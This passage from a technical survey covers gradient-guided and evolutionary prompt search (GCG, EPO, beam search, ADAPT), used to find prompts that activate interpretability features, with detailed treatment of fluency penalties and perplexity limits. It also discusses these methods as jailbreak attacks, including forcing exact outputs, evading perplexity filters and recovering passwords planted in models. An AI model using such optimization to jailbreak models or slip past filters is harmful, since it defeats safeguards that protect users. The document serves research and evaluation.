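GCG differs from AutoPrompt in step 4. AutoPrompt chooses one position and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG spreads its tests over all positions. Suppose only two of the 20 positions currently offer an improvement. A search that picks one position at random misses both in 90% of its steps. GCG tests about 26 replacements at each position, so about 51 of its 512 copies change one of the two useful positions. However, it samples only a tenth of each position's list of candidate tokens, so it can miss the best one.

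Zou and colleagues found that this seemingly minor change had a surprisingly large effect. They had GCG and AutoPrompt search for prompts that make a model output a given string exactly, using the same shortlist size and number of tests per step. On the open model Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Meta's open model Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%.

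The comparison also included PEZ, which adjusts continuous embeddings in small steps instead of swapping one token for another. At each step, it rounds the embeddings to the nearest tokens, computes the gradient at the rounded point, and uses that gradient to update the continuous embeddings. Small steps make better use of the gradient, but the search still has to end on real tokens, and PEZ never produced the prescribed string on either model.

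For very short prompts, a method without gradients can do better than GCG. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) describes a search that builds a prompt backwards, each time testing every token in the vocabulary and adding the one that most raises the probability of the desired output. This search is guaranteed to find the best one-token prompt, and it generally outperformed GCG on prompts of up to three tokens. With a vocabulary like GPT-2's, it takes about 50,000 evaluations for each token of the prompt, while the paper's GCG runs used about 26,000 in total. For a latent that may depend on one or two tokens, trying every token could still be worthwhile, because it covers all possible one-token prompts.

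GCG also works with losses that involve many internal values at once. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, started from a direction in the residual stream that makes a model answer in German. Akar obtained the direction by averaging the difference in activations between German and English versions of the same instructions. Adding it to the residual stream gives a set of target activations $\bar h$. GCG then looks for a suffix, a string of tokens at the end of the prompt, that produces the same activations without any intervention:

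$$L(x) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{t} \big\| h^{(\ell)}_t(x) - \bar h^{(\ell)}_t \big\|^2$$

The sums run over four layers $\ell$ and a few fixed token positions $t$. The suffixes reproduced the effect of the direction almost perfectly, so text alone could do what had previously required changing the model's activations. Akar also optimized suffixes made of arbitrary embeddings that need not match any token. Comparing the two kinds of suffix shows roughly how much worse the optimization does when it is restricted to real tokens. An interpretability researcher could use the same comparison after a failed search. If arbitrary embeddings reach the objective and tokens don't, either no text reaches it or the token search missed text that does.

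### How well the gradient predicts

GCG relies on the shortlist in step 3 containing good replacements. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins tested this in *ADAPT*, using SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They first ran GCG six times in parallel for each latent to find ten-token prompts that activate it strongly. For 50 latents, they then revisited the prompts that the most and least successful runs had passed through. They generated 64 new replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best predicted effect and recorded which ones raised the activation.

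The improvements were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 ranks, so a token near the bottom was about as likely to help as one near the top. If the predictions were accurate, most of the improvements would have come from the top ranks. The top ranks did contain a disproportionate share of the total gain, because the few very good replacements tended to be there.

The gradient still helps to narrow down the vocabulary, but it is a poor guide to the order of the tokens that remain. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the 1,024 tokens were already the top 0.4%. When the researchers drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those with better predicted effects produced more improvements. A longer shortlist would hardly reduce the share of replacements that help, but it would make the rare large gains harder to find.

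The narrowing also loses some good tokens. Cardoso and colleagues generated another 64 replacements without the gradient, by drawing tokens to which the model assigned high probability at that point in the text. Many of the improvements among these had very good gradient ranks, but a second cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting, had very bad ones. GCG would almost never propose the tokens in that cluster, so it could easily miss a counterexample that depends on a comma or a line break. Drawing some replacements from the model's predictions, as the search algorithm in *ADAPT* does, takes little compute and covers this gap.

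### How much depends on the starting text

GCG makes random choices in step 4, and a greedy search can't easily undo an early choice. To see how much this matters, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts, on 50 latents chosen mostly for their difficulty. Among runs from the same prompt, the median gap between the highest and lowest final activation was 20% of the latent's strongest activation on a reference set of texts.

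A gap of that size can determine whether a search finds a counterexample. In the earlier example, the latent peaks at 40 and a false positive must exceed 20. The typical gap is then 8, so one run might finish at 24 and another, from the same starting prompt, at 16. Someone who made only the second run would report finding no counterexample to the label.

One of the two starting prompts was written by a language model, and the other consisted of random tokens. The model-written prompt led to the higher activation in 62% of comparisons. This is modest support for starting from natural text, and it probably overstates the benefit, because Cardoso and colleagues chose these two prompts for having done best and worst out of six in an earlier benchmark. With only one prompt of each kind, the result could also reflect the particular words in them. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) also adds warm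 starts to GCG, which means starting from a text that is already promising instead of an arbitrary one.

The runs in *ADAPT* were also short. Each took 50 steps with 32 tests per step, for a total of 1,600 tests, while the original settings allow 160 times as many. Longer runs might produce more similar results, or they might only become more firmly stuck in different local optima. For a fixed amount of computation, several runs from different starting texts are a sensible precaution, because the result of any single run depends heavily on chance.

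### Replacing the backward pass with a prediction

If GCG can work with a gradient that orders tokens so poorly, it may not need the exact gradient at all. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, leave out the backward pass and estimate the gradient from activations that the forward pass has already computed:

$$\hat g = A h + b$$

Here $h$ contains the activations at layer 18, and $\hat g$ contains an estimated gradient for every position that the search may change. The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ come from a linear regression on examples with known gradients. The rest of GCG stays the same. The estimate $\hat g$ determines the shortlists, and the exact loss still determines which replacement to keep, so a bad estimate wastes tests but doesn't change the score of any text tested.

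On 320 test prompts, the versions with exact and predicted gradients succeeded about equally often. With Qwen2.5-3B, exact gradients succeeded 49.4% of the time and predicted ones 50.9%. With Llama-2-7B, the rates were 17.2% and 19.4%. These differences are well within the margin of error. The version with predicted gradients processed 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts in the same time.

That speed-up implies that computing gradients had taken between a third and two thirds of the time. This seems to conflict with Zou and colleagues' remark that the tests account for most of the computation, so the benefit probably depends on the number of tests per step and how efficiently the software runs them in parallel. A search that tests 512 texts at every step may gain much less.

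The predictions don't have to be very accurate. In a related experiment, Ciosek and colleagues changed embeddings directly instead of replacing tokens. The cosine similarity between the predicted and exact gradients averaged between 0.33 and 0.43, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. On one of the two benchmarks, the less accurate predictor led to more successes than the more accurate one.

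It would be useful to know how well GCG works without the gradient, when it draws replacements at random but still tests them. Ciosek and colleagues tried random suffixes, which succeeded on 5.9% of the prompts with Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% with Llama-2-7B, but as they point out, they didn't test alternatives to each suffix. The comparison therefore shows that searching helps, but not how much the gradient and the tests each contribute.

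For interpretability, the main drawback is that the regression has to be repeated for every new model, layer, objective and kind of prompt, and each latent is a new objective. Ciosek and colleagues fitted their predictor on 16,640 examples, each of which required an exact gradient, while a GCG run with the original settings computes only 500. The predictor therefore starts to save backward passes after about 33 such runs on the same objective. A researcher who wants to test one label on each of a thousand latents would be better off with ordinary GCG. Predicted gradients make more sense for a claim about a single circuit, where the objective stays the same across many searches on different sentences.

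## Fluency penalties and other limits on the text

GCG's objective doesn't reward readable text, so the search usually returns a jumble of word fragments and punctuation, often in several scripts. Such a string can't count against a claim that covers only ordinary English. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the objective for text to which a language model assigns low probability.

### Penalizing improbable text

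Cross-entropy measures how improbable a text is per token. For a text $x$ with $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{CE}(x) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that a scoring model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Perplexity is $e^{\mathrm{CE}(x)}$. Here is the calculation for a four-token text with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | $-\ln p$ |
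|---|---|---|
| The | 1/10 | 2.30 |
| ship | 1/40 | 3.69 |
| sank | 1/20 | 3.00 |
| slowly | 1/20 | 3.00 |

The last column averages 3.00, so the perplexity is $e^{3.00}$, or 20. The text is as improbable as one in which each token was picked from 20 equally likely options. If a search replaces "slowly" with a token of probability 1/200,000, the cross-entropy rises to 5.30 and the perplexity to 200. In a twelve-token text that also started at 20, the same replacement would raise the perplexity only to about 43, because the increase is averaged over more tokens.

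Thompson and colleagues subtract the cross-entropy from the quantity $f(x)$ that the search is trying to raise:

$$F_\lambda(x) = f(x) - \lambda\, \mathrm{CE}(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of cross-entropy lowers the score. Suppose the odd token in the example raises a latent's activation by 2. It also raises the cross-entropy by 2.30, so with $\lambda = 1$ the score falls by 0.30 and the search rejects the token. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the score rises by 0.85 and the search keeps it.

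If the model under study also scores the text, the penalty adds little computation because the forward pass already gives the next-token probabilities. Another model can do the scoring if it uses the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues found that larger scoring models took more computation but led to prompts that were easier to understand.

The best $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the search objective. A weight that suits a logit difference of 3 or 4 would hardly restrain a search on a latent that peaks at 40. The best value also varies between features on the same scale, so EPO tries a range of weights at once, from 0.1 to 10.

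A penalty can also trap a search that changes one token at a time. When an important word consists of two tokens, replacing only one tends to produce a non-word, which the search rejects because of the penalty. The search may then never reach a better word that requires changing both.

### What counts as ordinary text

Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B to score real twelve-token passages from The Pile. The passages' cross-entropy averaged 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The researchers treat a prompt with a cross-entropy below 6, about two standard deviations above the average, as reasonably within the range of real text. As perplexities, the average is about 40, one standard deviation above it is about 121, and the limit is about 403.

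These numbers would be high for a whole article, but short texts give the model little context to predict from. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022), GPT-2 large scored 2,786 passages from carefully edited Wikipedia articles. Most passages under 25 tokens had a perplexity between 100 and 1,000, and longer passages generally had lower perplexity. Two sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77 and 188 separately but 61 together. A perplexity limit therefore has to account for the length of the text.

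Graham and colleagues accept outputs of 10 to 100 tokens with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range chosen to match human writing. The upper bound is generous. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100 and would lie nearly five standard deviations above the average for the Pile passages. The lower bound is meant to exclude repetition, but it would also exclude about a quarter of real twelve-token passages if the Pile scores are roughly normally distributed. The comparison is rough because the scoring models differ.

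### What fluency costs

The trade-off is clear in the prompts that Thompson and colleagues found for "dog". The table shows how far the logit of "dog" exceeds the highest other logit. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the weights at which each prompt would score better than the other six.

| Part of the prompt | Perplexity | Cross-entropy | Lead of "dog" | Best when $\lambda$ is |
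|---|---|---|---|---|
| "quickly startle a" | 72 | 4.28 | −1.58 | above 10.9 |
| "quickly startle your" | 91 | 4.51 | 0.97 | 5.1 to 10.9 |
| "quickly rile your" | 94 | 4.54 | 1.13 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| "canine not running is shown" | 208 | 5.34 | 3.24 | 0.71 to 2.7 |
| "canine not running and shown" | 341 | 5.83 | 3.59 | 0.33 to 0.71 |
| "shown standing1" | 6,718 | 8.81 | 4.57 | 0.05 to 0.33 |
| "canine reading Bh triv" | 18,840 | 9.84 | 4.62 | below 0.05 |

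The most fluent prompt fails at the task because its lead is negative. Changing "a" to "your" makes the lead positive and raises cross-entropy by only 0.23. At the least fluent end of the list, perplexity nearly triples while the lead grows by 0.05. A cross-entropy limit of 6 would keep the first five prompts and reduce the best lead from 4.62 to 3.59.

Requiring fluent text can remove the advantage of searching over scanning a corpus. Thompson and colleagues also searched for prompts that push the residual stream of Pythia-12B in randomly chosen directions. With no limit on the text, EPO's best prompts aligned with these directions more strongly than anything in a scan of 100 million tokens of The Pile. When they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better, so the search's advantage for random directions came from unnatural text. Searching still helped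 for the neuron that responds to "for example". At a cross-entropy of 4, optimized prompts activated it 1 to 1.5 units more strongly than passages from the corpus did.

### Other ways to limit the text

A penalty doesn't rule anything out, since a high enough activation can pay for any amount of gibberish. Other limits exclude different texts:

| Limit | What it excludes | What can still get through |
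|---|---|---|
| Constant penalty | Nothing outright | Gibberish with a very high score |
| Hard threshold | All text above the threshold | Strange text just below it |
| Growing penalty | Nothing outright | Gibberish, especially early in the run |
| Start from real text | Nothing | Text that has drifted far from the original |
| Limit on edits | Text far from the original, however natural | An absurd word in an ordinary sentence |
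| Paraphrase | Text with a different meaning | Unusual ways of putting the same thing |

A hard threshold suits a universal claim best because it defines exactly which texts the claim covers. If the claim covers all twelve-token texts with a cross-entropy below 6, a text that scores 9 is excluded, however high its activation. But a search starting from random tokens gets no guidance, because all the neighbouring texts are over the limit too.

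The search algorithm in *ADAPT* can combine a threshold $\tau$ with a penalty:

$$F(x) = f(x) - \lambda_k \max\big(0,\, \mathrm{CE}(x) - \tau\big)$$

Text below the threshold pays nothing, and text above it pays for the excess. The weight also grows with the step number $k$:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(k - k_{\mathrm{mid}})}}$$

Cardoso and colleagues set $\lambda_{\max}$ to 3 in their benchmark. If, for illustration, the midpoint were 12 and the steepness $s$ were 0.5, the weight would be 0.01 at the first step, 1.5 at the twelfth and 2.9 at the twentieth. The search can thus pass through gibberish early on but has to reach more fluent text later. But the algorithm returns the surviving prompt with the highest activation, whatever its fluency, so even a strict schedule doesn't guarantee a natural result.

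A search can postpone fluency further by optimizing for it only at the end. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) searched for English sentences that translation software handles badly. They started from real sentences, reasoning that the search would then only have to preserve good grammar. One version of their method first optimizes for difficulty, with a grammar classifier to restrain it, and then spends 40 steps only lowering perplexity.

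The first phase turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today". The second phase turned that into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today", which is grammatical but about a different subject. Starting from real text therefore didn't preserve the grammar or the subject. In a search for counterexamples, the second phase could also lose the departure that the first had found, so the researcher would have to measure it again.

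Kalikman and colleagues' other version replaces only whole words, using a list of about 10,000, and usually changes one to three words. The list rules out fragments like "frontd", and the small number of changes keeps most of the original text. Even so, one resulting message to a customer reads "it was my cable to assist you today". Limiting edits keeps the result close to a natural text, but changing a single word can make a sentence absurd.

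They also tried a paraphrasing model, DIPPER. On scales from 1 to 5, people rated its sentences 4.0 for grammar and 4.4 for plausibility, the same as the originals. But paraphrasing reduced an automatic translation-quality score less than the two-phase search did, from 0.93 to 0.88 rather than to 0.82. In a test of the "ships" latent, a faithful paraphrase of a text about ships is still about ships, so paraphrasing is a good way to look for false negatives. It is less useful for finding false positives, because it can't introduce a new subject.

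### Counting pairs of tokens

All the limits based on cross-entropy rely on a neural network to judge the text, and a search might exploit that network's own mistakes. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, use a table of counts instead. They counted how often each pair of adjacent tokens, called a bigram, occurs in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and forum posts. The probability of a token then depends only on the one before it:

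$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-1}) = \frac{C(w_{i-1}, w_i)}{C(w_{i-1})}$$

$C$ is the number of occurrences, and they add one to the count of every pair so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. They compute the perplexity from the seven pairs in each window of eight tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_2 = \left( \prod_{i=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_{i-1})} \right)^{1/7}$$

A text passes if every window scores below 38,276, a threshold that accepts 99.9% of real text. Looking up a count is much faster than running a language model, and a researcher can see exactly which pair made a text fail. The measure also does not depend on the model under study. On ordinary text, it correlates well with Llama-2-7B's perplexity.

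The threshold is very lenient. If six of the seven pairs in a window each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, the window fails only if the seventh has a probability below about 1 in 120 trillion. Counts from a trillion tokens never give an estimate that low, so one bizarre pair in an otherwise ordinary window always passes. Two pairs at about 1 in 350 million each would make the window fail. Pair counts also don't capture anything that depends on more distant words, so a chain of common pairs can pass without making sense as a sentence.

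The measure also favors some kinds of natural text over others. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 English requests and found that the filter rejected 68.7% of them in Finnish and 29.0% in German, but only 0.3% of the originals. They attribute this to a mostly English text collection and a tokenizer that handles some languages poorly. This filter would remove most of the texts that could test a claim that a latent represents Finnish text.

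### Where low perplexity misleads

Repetition lowers perplexity because a model assigns a higher probability to a phrase that has already appeared in the text. When Wang, Deng and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each Wikipedia passage once, the average perplexity fell from 412 to 36. A few extreme scores inflate the first average, but perplexity rose for only 2.4% of the passages. In a related test, removing just the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280.

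*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes the same problem in an evaluation of interpretability methods. After altering a model's internal features, the researchers scored its output with Llama-3.1-8B and found that perplexity didn't match their measure of coherence. They suspected that repetitive output caused the mismatch and gave the perplexity results little weight. *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on watermarking generated text, reports perplexity only because the field expects it. In a search for counterexamples, a fluency penalty can reward filling the prompt with copies of one phrase, because repeated text is predictable even when it doesn't read naturally.

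The score also depends on which model computes it. Models assign different probabilities to the same text and may tokenize it differently, so a limit of 6 calibrated on Pythia-12B doesn't carry over to another model. If the model under study scores its own inputs, any text to which it wrongly assigns a high probability counts as natural.

Graham and colleagues nevertheless found that cross-entropy agreed closely with human judgement. Five people rated the fluency of 80 story sentences from 0 to 5, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy. The sentences came from four methods, 20 from each, and one method was asking GPT-4o to write the sentence, which produces far more fluent text than token replacement does. Much of the correlation may therefore come from differences between methods. The result is good evidence that cross-entropy separates prose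 from gibberish, but weaker evidence that it can rank the outputs of a single search.

Perplexity becomes a much less reliable measure of fluency when a search optimizes for it directly. The two-phase search of Kalikman and colleagues ended with an average perplexity of 68.5, against 69.3 for the original sentences, but human raters scored the optimized sentences much lower. In a sample of 25 originals and their altered versions, the optimized sentences received 2.4 for grammar and 2.8 for plausibility, compared with 4.0 and 4.4 for the originals. The whole-word version had a much higher perplexity, 224.9, yet scored slightly better, at 2.9 and 3.0. The gap between the two versions is small enough to be chance, but the gap between either version and the originals is not. A search that minimizes perplexity will find text whose fluency the scoring model overestimates, even though perplexity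 agrees with human ratings in a less optimized sample.

A fluent text can also meet the search objective without doing the intended task. The sentence in which "shingles" primed the medical sense of "rash" was obvious nonsense, but another case from the same benchmark is subtler. It starts with "He installed new locks and an advanced alarm system". EPO added "however" at the end, which made the model predict that the house was "vulnerable" instead of "secure". A fluency limit would not rule out "however", but adding it reveals little about how the model determines whether a house is secure.

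Graham and colleagues checked 20 stories by hand to see how common such tricks were. EPO had inserted the target word in eight, used a double meaning in one and reversed the implication with a conjunction in another. In a variant where a language model periodically rewrites the prompts, they found two insertions and neither of the other tricks.

### Whether a penalty helps the search

Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty, besides keeping text natural, steers a search away from dead ends full of gibberish or makes the results easier to interpret. They found no support for either idea.

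In the first test, the researchers ran GCG on 50 mostly difficult latents with a constant penalty, setting $\lambda$ to 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Larger penalties led to lower activations across the whole set, so the penalty was hindering the search. As they point out, this doesn't directly test their own schedule, which applies almost no penalty in the early steps.

In the second test, three raters, one of them an author of the paper, compared prompts for 60 latents. For each latent, they saw an explanation, corpus passages that activated it, and one prompt each from plain GCG, GCG with $\lambda = 1$, and the full *ADAPT* algorithm. They scored the prompts from 1, for no discernible pattern, to 5, for an obvious pattern that matched the passages. The raters' agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

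The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. For plain GCG, prompts with higher activations tended to be clearer (correlation 0.645), so a penalty that lowers activation could make a prompt more fluent but harder to interpret. The full algorithm produced clearly better prompts than either version of GCG, but it starts from a different kind of search, so the improvement can't be attributed to its late penalty.

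These results are evidence against adding a fluency penalty by default, but the second is weaker than it looks because a weight of 1 may have been too small. At that weight, a 10% gain in activation for a latent that peaks at 40 would offset a 4-unit increase in cross-entropy, which is enough to raise the perplexity of an average Pile passage from 40 to about 2,200. The raters may have been comparing one kind of gibberish with another, and they didn't judge any prompts made with the larger weights.

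The ratings also measured whether a reader could recognize the latent's pattern, not whether the text was natural. Removing the fluency penalty may help someone trying to see what a latent responds to. But someone testing a claim about ordinary English still needs a way to keep the search within ordinary English, even if that lowers the activations. If the claim covers a wider domain, whether gibberish can refute it is a separate question.

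## Evolutionary and hybrid prompt search

GCG changes one token per step, but some improvements need two changes at once. Suppose a search tests the "ships" latent on a text that contains the word "piano", and the latent would respond strongly, and wrongly, to "zeppelin". Suppose also that the tokenizer splits these words into "pi" and "ano", and "zepp" and "elin". The direct route from "piano" to "zeppelin" then runs through "zeppano" or "pielin". The numbers in this table are invented, and the score is again the activation minus $\lambda$ times the cross-entropy:

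| Word in the text | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score with $\lambda = 1$ | Score with $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| piano | 2.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 1.60 |
| zeppano | 2.5 | 4.8 | −2.3 | 2.02 |
| pielin | 2.0 | 4.8 | −2.8 | 1.52 |
| zeppelin | 8.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 7.58 |

With $\lambda = 1$, both non-words score below "piano", so a search that accepts only improvements never reaches "zeppelin". GCG as published must move to one of its altered copies at every step, but a copy that changes an unimportant word elsewhere usually scores better than one that contains "zeppano".

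The gradient doesn't point to the pair either. If the embeddings at positions $r$ and $s$ change by $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_s$, the loss changes by

$$\Delta L \approx g_r^\top \Delta_r + g_s^\top \Delta_s + \Delta_r^\top H_{rs}\, \Delta_s + \dots$$

where $H_{rs}$ holds the second derivatives that involve both positions. The shortlists use only the first two terms, while most of the benefit of completing "zeppelin" comes from the interaction between the two tokens. Testing pairs directly takes too long. A twelve-token text has 66 pairs of positions, which with GPT-2's vocabulary gives about $1.7 \times 10^{11}$ two-token replacements. Even with shortlists of 512 tokens per position, 17 million remain.

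### A population with several fluency weights

EPO, the algorithm that Thompson and colleagues built on GCG, develops several prompts at once and gives each a different fluency weight. With their settings, it works as follows:

1. Fill $M = 8$ slots with prompts of twelve random tokens. Give each slot its own $\lambda$, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. The values are roughly 0.1, 0.19, 0.37, 0.72, 1.4, 2.7, 5.2 and 10.
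2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the penalized objective.
3. At each position of each prompt, list the $k = 512$ tokens with the best predicted effect.
4. Make $r = 32$ children of each prompt. In each child, replace the token at one random position with a token from that position's list.
5. Compute the activation and cross-entropy of all 256 children. For each of the eight values of $\lambda$, keep the child with the highest score.
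6. Every 30 steps, restart the population. Draw a weight at random between 0.667 and 6, keep only the prompt that scores best with that weight, and discard the rest.
7. Stop after $T = 300$ steps.

EPO can get past some non-words because step 5 selects children for each slot regardless of which slot they came from. In the example, "zeppano" scores better than "piano" in the slot with $\lambda = 0.1$, because a small gain in activation outweighs the weak penalty. If a child of that prompt then completes "zeppelin", it scores better than "piano" at every weight and can replace the prompts in the other slots too. But this works only if the first change raises the activation, since otherwise "zeppano" would not score better than "piano" at any positive weight. Graham and colleagues had this problem with passwords planted in models, where neither EPO nor GCG recovered any password longer than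 one token.

One child can fill several slots in step 5. Thompson and colleagues also tried requiring a different child for each slot, which performed substantially worse. They added restarts because both EPO and GCG often got stuck. A restart makes the results worse at first, but after about ten steps they are typically much better at every level of fluency. All prompts after a restart descend from a single one, so restarts don't preserve variety among the prompts.

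EPO reduces to GCG when $M = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$. The objective then has no penalty, step 5 keeps the child with the highest activation, and restarts discard nothing because there is only one prompt.

A full EPO run tests 76,800 children and takes about 200 seconds on one RTX A6000 GPU. GCG with its original settings tests 256,000 texts. Thompson and colleagues did not tune EPO's settings systematically. In their experience, a smaller $k$ makes the search settle faster but on less fluent prompts, and they used $k = 32$ for adversarial attacks. They suggest starting with a small $k$ and increasing it during the run.

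### The Pareto frontier

EPO returns a range of prompts rather than a single best one. A prompt is on the Pareto frontier if no other prompt found is at least as good on both activation and cross-entropy and better on at least one of them. For one neuron in layer 27 of Pythia-12B, the published frontier has seven prompts. The most fluent, "wont get it. I think Jace is the best.", has a perplexity of 25 and an activation of −0.11. Changing its ending to "the surprise m" raises the perplexity to 62 and the activation to 3.02. The prompt with the highest activation, "selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m", has a perplexity of 1,559 and an activation of 4.59. Five of the seven are versions of the sentence about Jace, so the number of prompts on a frontier can overstate how varied they are.

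EPO's selection can also miss part of the frontier. Take three prompts with these invented values:

| Prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | $1 - 3\lambda$ |
| B | 4 | 2 | $2 - 4\lambda$ |
| C | 5 | 4 | $4 - 5\lambda$ |

B is on the frontier because A has a lower activation and C is less fluent. But B scores better than A only when $\lambda$ is below 1, and better than C only when $\lambda$ is above 2, so no value of $\lambda$ selects it. If the claim covers text with a cross-entropy up to 4.5, B is the strongest prompt in the domain, but EPO's final population would not contain it. A researcher with a fixed cross-entropy limit should therefore store every child tested and apply the limit to all of them.

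Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, used EPO to search for eight-token prompts that push a model's activations away from traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They ran a population of 100 prompts for 1,000 steps, which required about 40 times as many gradient computations as the original settings. At restarts, they refilled the empty slots with new prompts.

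Saini and colleagues set no fluency limit and reported results along the whole frontier between fluency and strength. The strongest prompts were often fragmented or mixed several languages. Starting the search from a short phrase such as "Please answer honestly" led to more fluent prompts without much loss of strength. Reporting the whole frontier is sensible when the aim is to measure how much strength is lost as prompts become more fluent. In a test of a claim, though, it makes it easy to choose a fluency limit afterwards that the desired prompt meets.

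### Proposing tokens from the model's predictions

The gradient reflects how well a token fits the words before it only through the penalty. The model's next-token probabilities measure this fit directly, so later methods also draw replacements from them. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (Shabalin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) does this for SAE latents in GPT-2 small and Gemma 1 2B. Its version of EPO always samples a replacement from the tokens the model predicts at that position, and four times out of five it also requires the token to be on the gradient shortlist.

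The algorithm also often changes several tokens at once. It replaces one token in every child, and replaces each of the others with probability 1.5 divided by the prompt length. For 20-token prompts, this is 7.5% per token, so about three quarters of the children differ from their parent in two or more places. In a tenth of cases, the algorithm also moves a token from one position to another. A run takes 750 steps with 128 children for each of eight weights, or 768,000 tests, ten times as many as in the original settings.

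Changing several tokens at once still doesn't make "zeppelin" easy to find, because the algorithm computes its predictions before it makes the changes. While the text contains "pi", the model is unlikely to predict "elin" next, so the two halves are unlikely to arrive together. Once "zepp" is in place, "elin" becomes a very likely proposal. Using model predictions therefore shortens the time the search spends on a non-word, but "zepp" must still survive a round of selection without "elin".

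Shabalin and colleagues found that the model gave high probability to odd fragments such as "increa", "secon" and "maneu" right after the marker that begins a text. These fragments dominated the first position of the prompts, and the fluency penalty also favoured them. The researchers removed them by placing the usual opening of a user's chat message before each prompt.

Insertions and deletions let a search pass through a non-word with less loss of score. It can insert "zepp" before "piano", insert "elin" after it, and then delete "piano". The text temporarily contains a stray fragment, but "piano" keeps contributing to the score until "zeppelin" replaces it. When Cardoso and colleagues ran EPO for the comparison in *ADAPT*, 50% of its operations were gradient-guided replacements, 20% were replacements sampled from the model's predictions, 15% were insertions, and 15% were deletions. Prompts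 could vary from 8 to 15 tokens.

### Beam search

Beam search, which HotFlip used to edit existing text, can also build a prompt from left to right. At each step, it samples several possible next tokens for each text in the beam from the model's predictions, scores the extended texts and keeps the best. Cardoso and colleagues tested a version based on BEAST, an attack on chatbots. They kept 128 texts in the beam and tried 32 extensions of each at every step, so building a ten-token prompt requires scoring about 41,000 texts.

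Beam search needs no gradient, and each forward pass gives both the latent's activation and the predictions for the next token. Multi-token words like "zeppelin" are less of an obstacle because the search samples "elin" after "zepp" is already there. The text ending in "zepp" only has to stay among the best 128 candidates for one step.

Beam search can't change earlier tokens. This limitation matters most when the objective measures the latent's activation at the last position, as Cardoso and colleagues' did. If the latent is active only on one particular word, the easiest way to keep the score high after each addition is to append that word again, even though changing the words before it might raise the activation more.

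### Replacing many tokens at once

Graham and colleagues proposed two variants of EPO that periodically rewrite large parts of a prompt. They argue that a series of single-token edits, each an improvement on the last, may never lead to text that is both fluent and strongly activating.

Every 50 steps, EPO-Assist sends GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation, with instructions to find common patterns and write new examples. Some must be grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts, and others should explore different guesses about what activates the latent. The new texts join the population, and EPO continues to edit them token by token. GPT-4o doesn't see the latent's label, so a misleading label can't affect what it writes. But for a latent labelled "ships", it would probably pick up the theme from the prompts and write more about ships, which doesn't help find false positives. The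 instructions would have to exclude the labelled concept.

EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps in a text using the words on both sides. Every 15 steps, the algorithm freezes the quarter of tokens on which the latent is most active. It also freezes each of the other tokens with a probability of 25%, to preserve some of the grammar, and LLaDA generates new tokens for the rest. In the 36-token prompts that Graham and colleagues used, this replaces about 20 tokens at once.

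Freezing assumes that the tokens on which a latent is active are the ones that make it active. That is reasonable for a latent that responds to particular words. But Thompson and colleagues found a neuron in layer 17 of Pythia-12B that responded mainly to words earlier in the prompt, and for such a feature LLaDA might overwrite the words that activate it. The method also needs a separate score for every token, so Graham and colleagues couldn't use it in their stories, where the objective is a single difference between two logits.

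Both variants add little computation. One EPO step takes about 1.05 seconds, a call to GPT-4o 6.8 seconds and a call to LLaDA 0.55 seconds. Over 150 steps, the GPT-4o calls add roughly 13% to the running time and the LLaDA calls roughly 3%. The gains over plain EPO are modest. Among texts with a cross-entropy of 3 to 9, EPO-Assist reached a higher activation than EPO on 57% of latents, and EPO-Inpainting did so on 60%. The 95% confidence interval for EPO-Assist runs from 47% to 66%, so it may be no better than EPO at this task.

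### Separate groups in *ADAPT*

The algorithm in *ADAPT* combines beam search with gradient-guided replacement and keeps three separate groups of prompts. Each group comes from its own beam search, which can also insert tokens in the middle of a text. The main search then runs for 25 steps. At each step, it chooses with equal probability between replacements from the gradient shortlist and replacements from the model's predictions.

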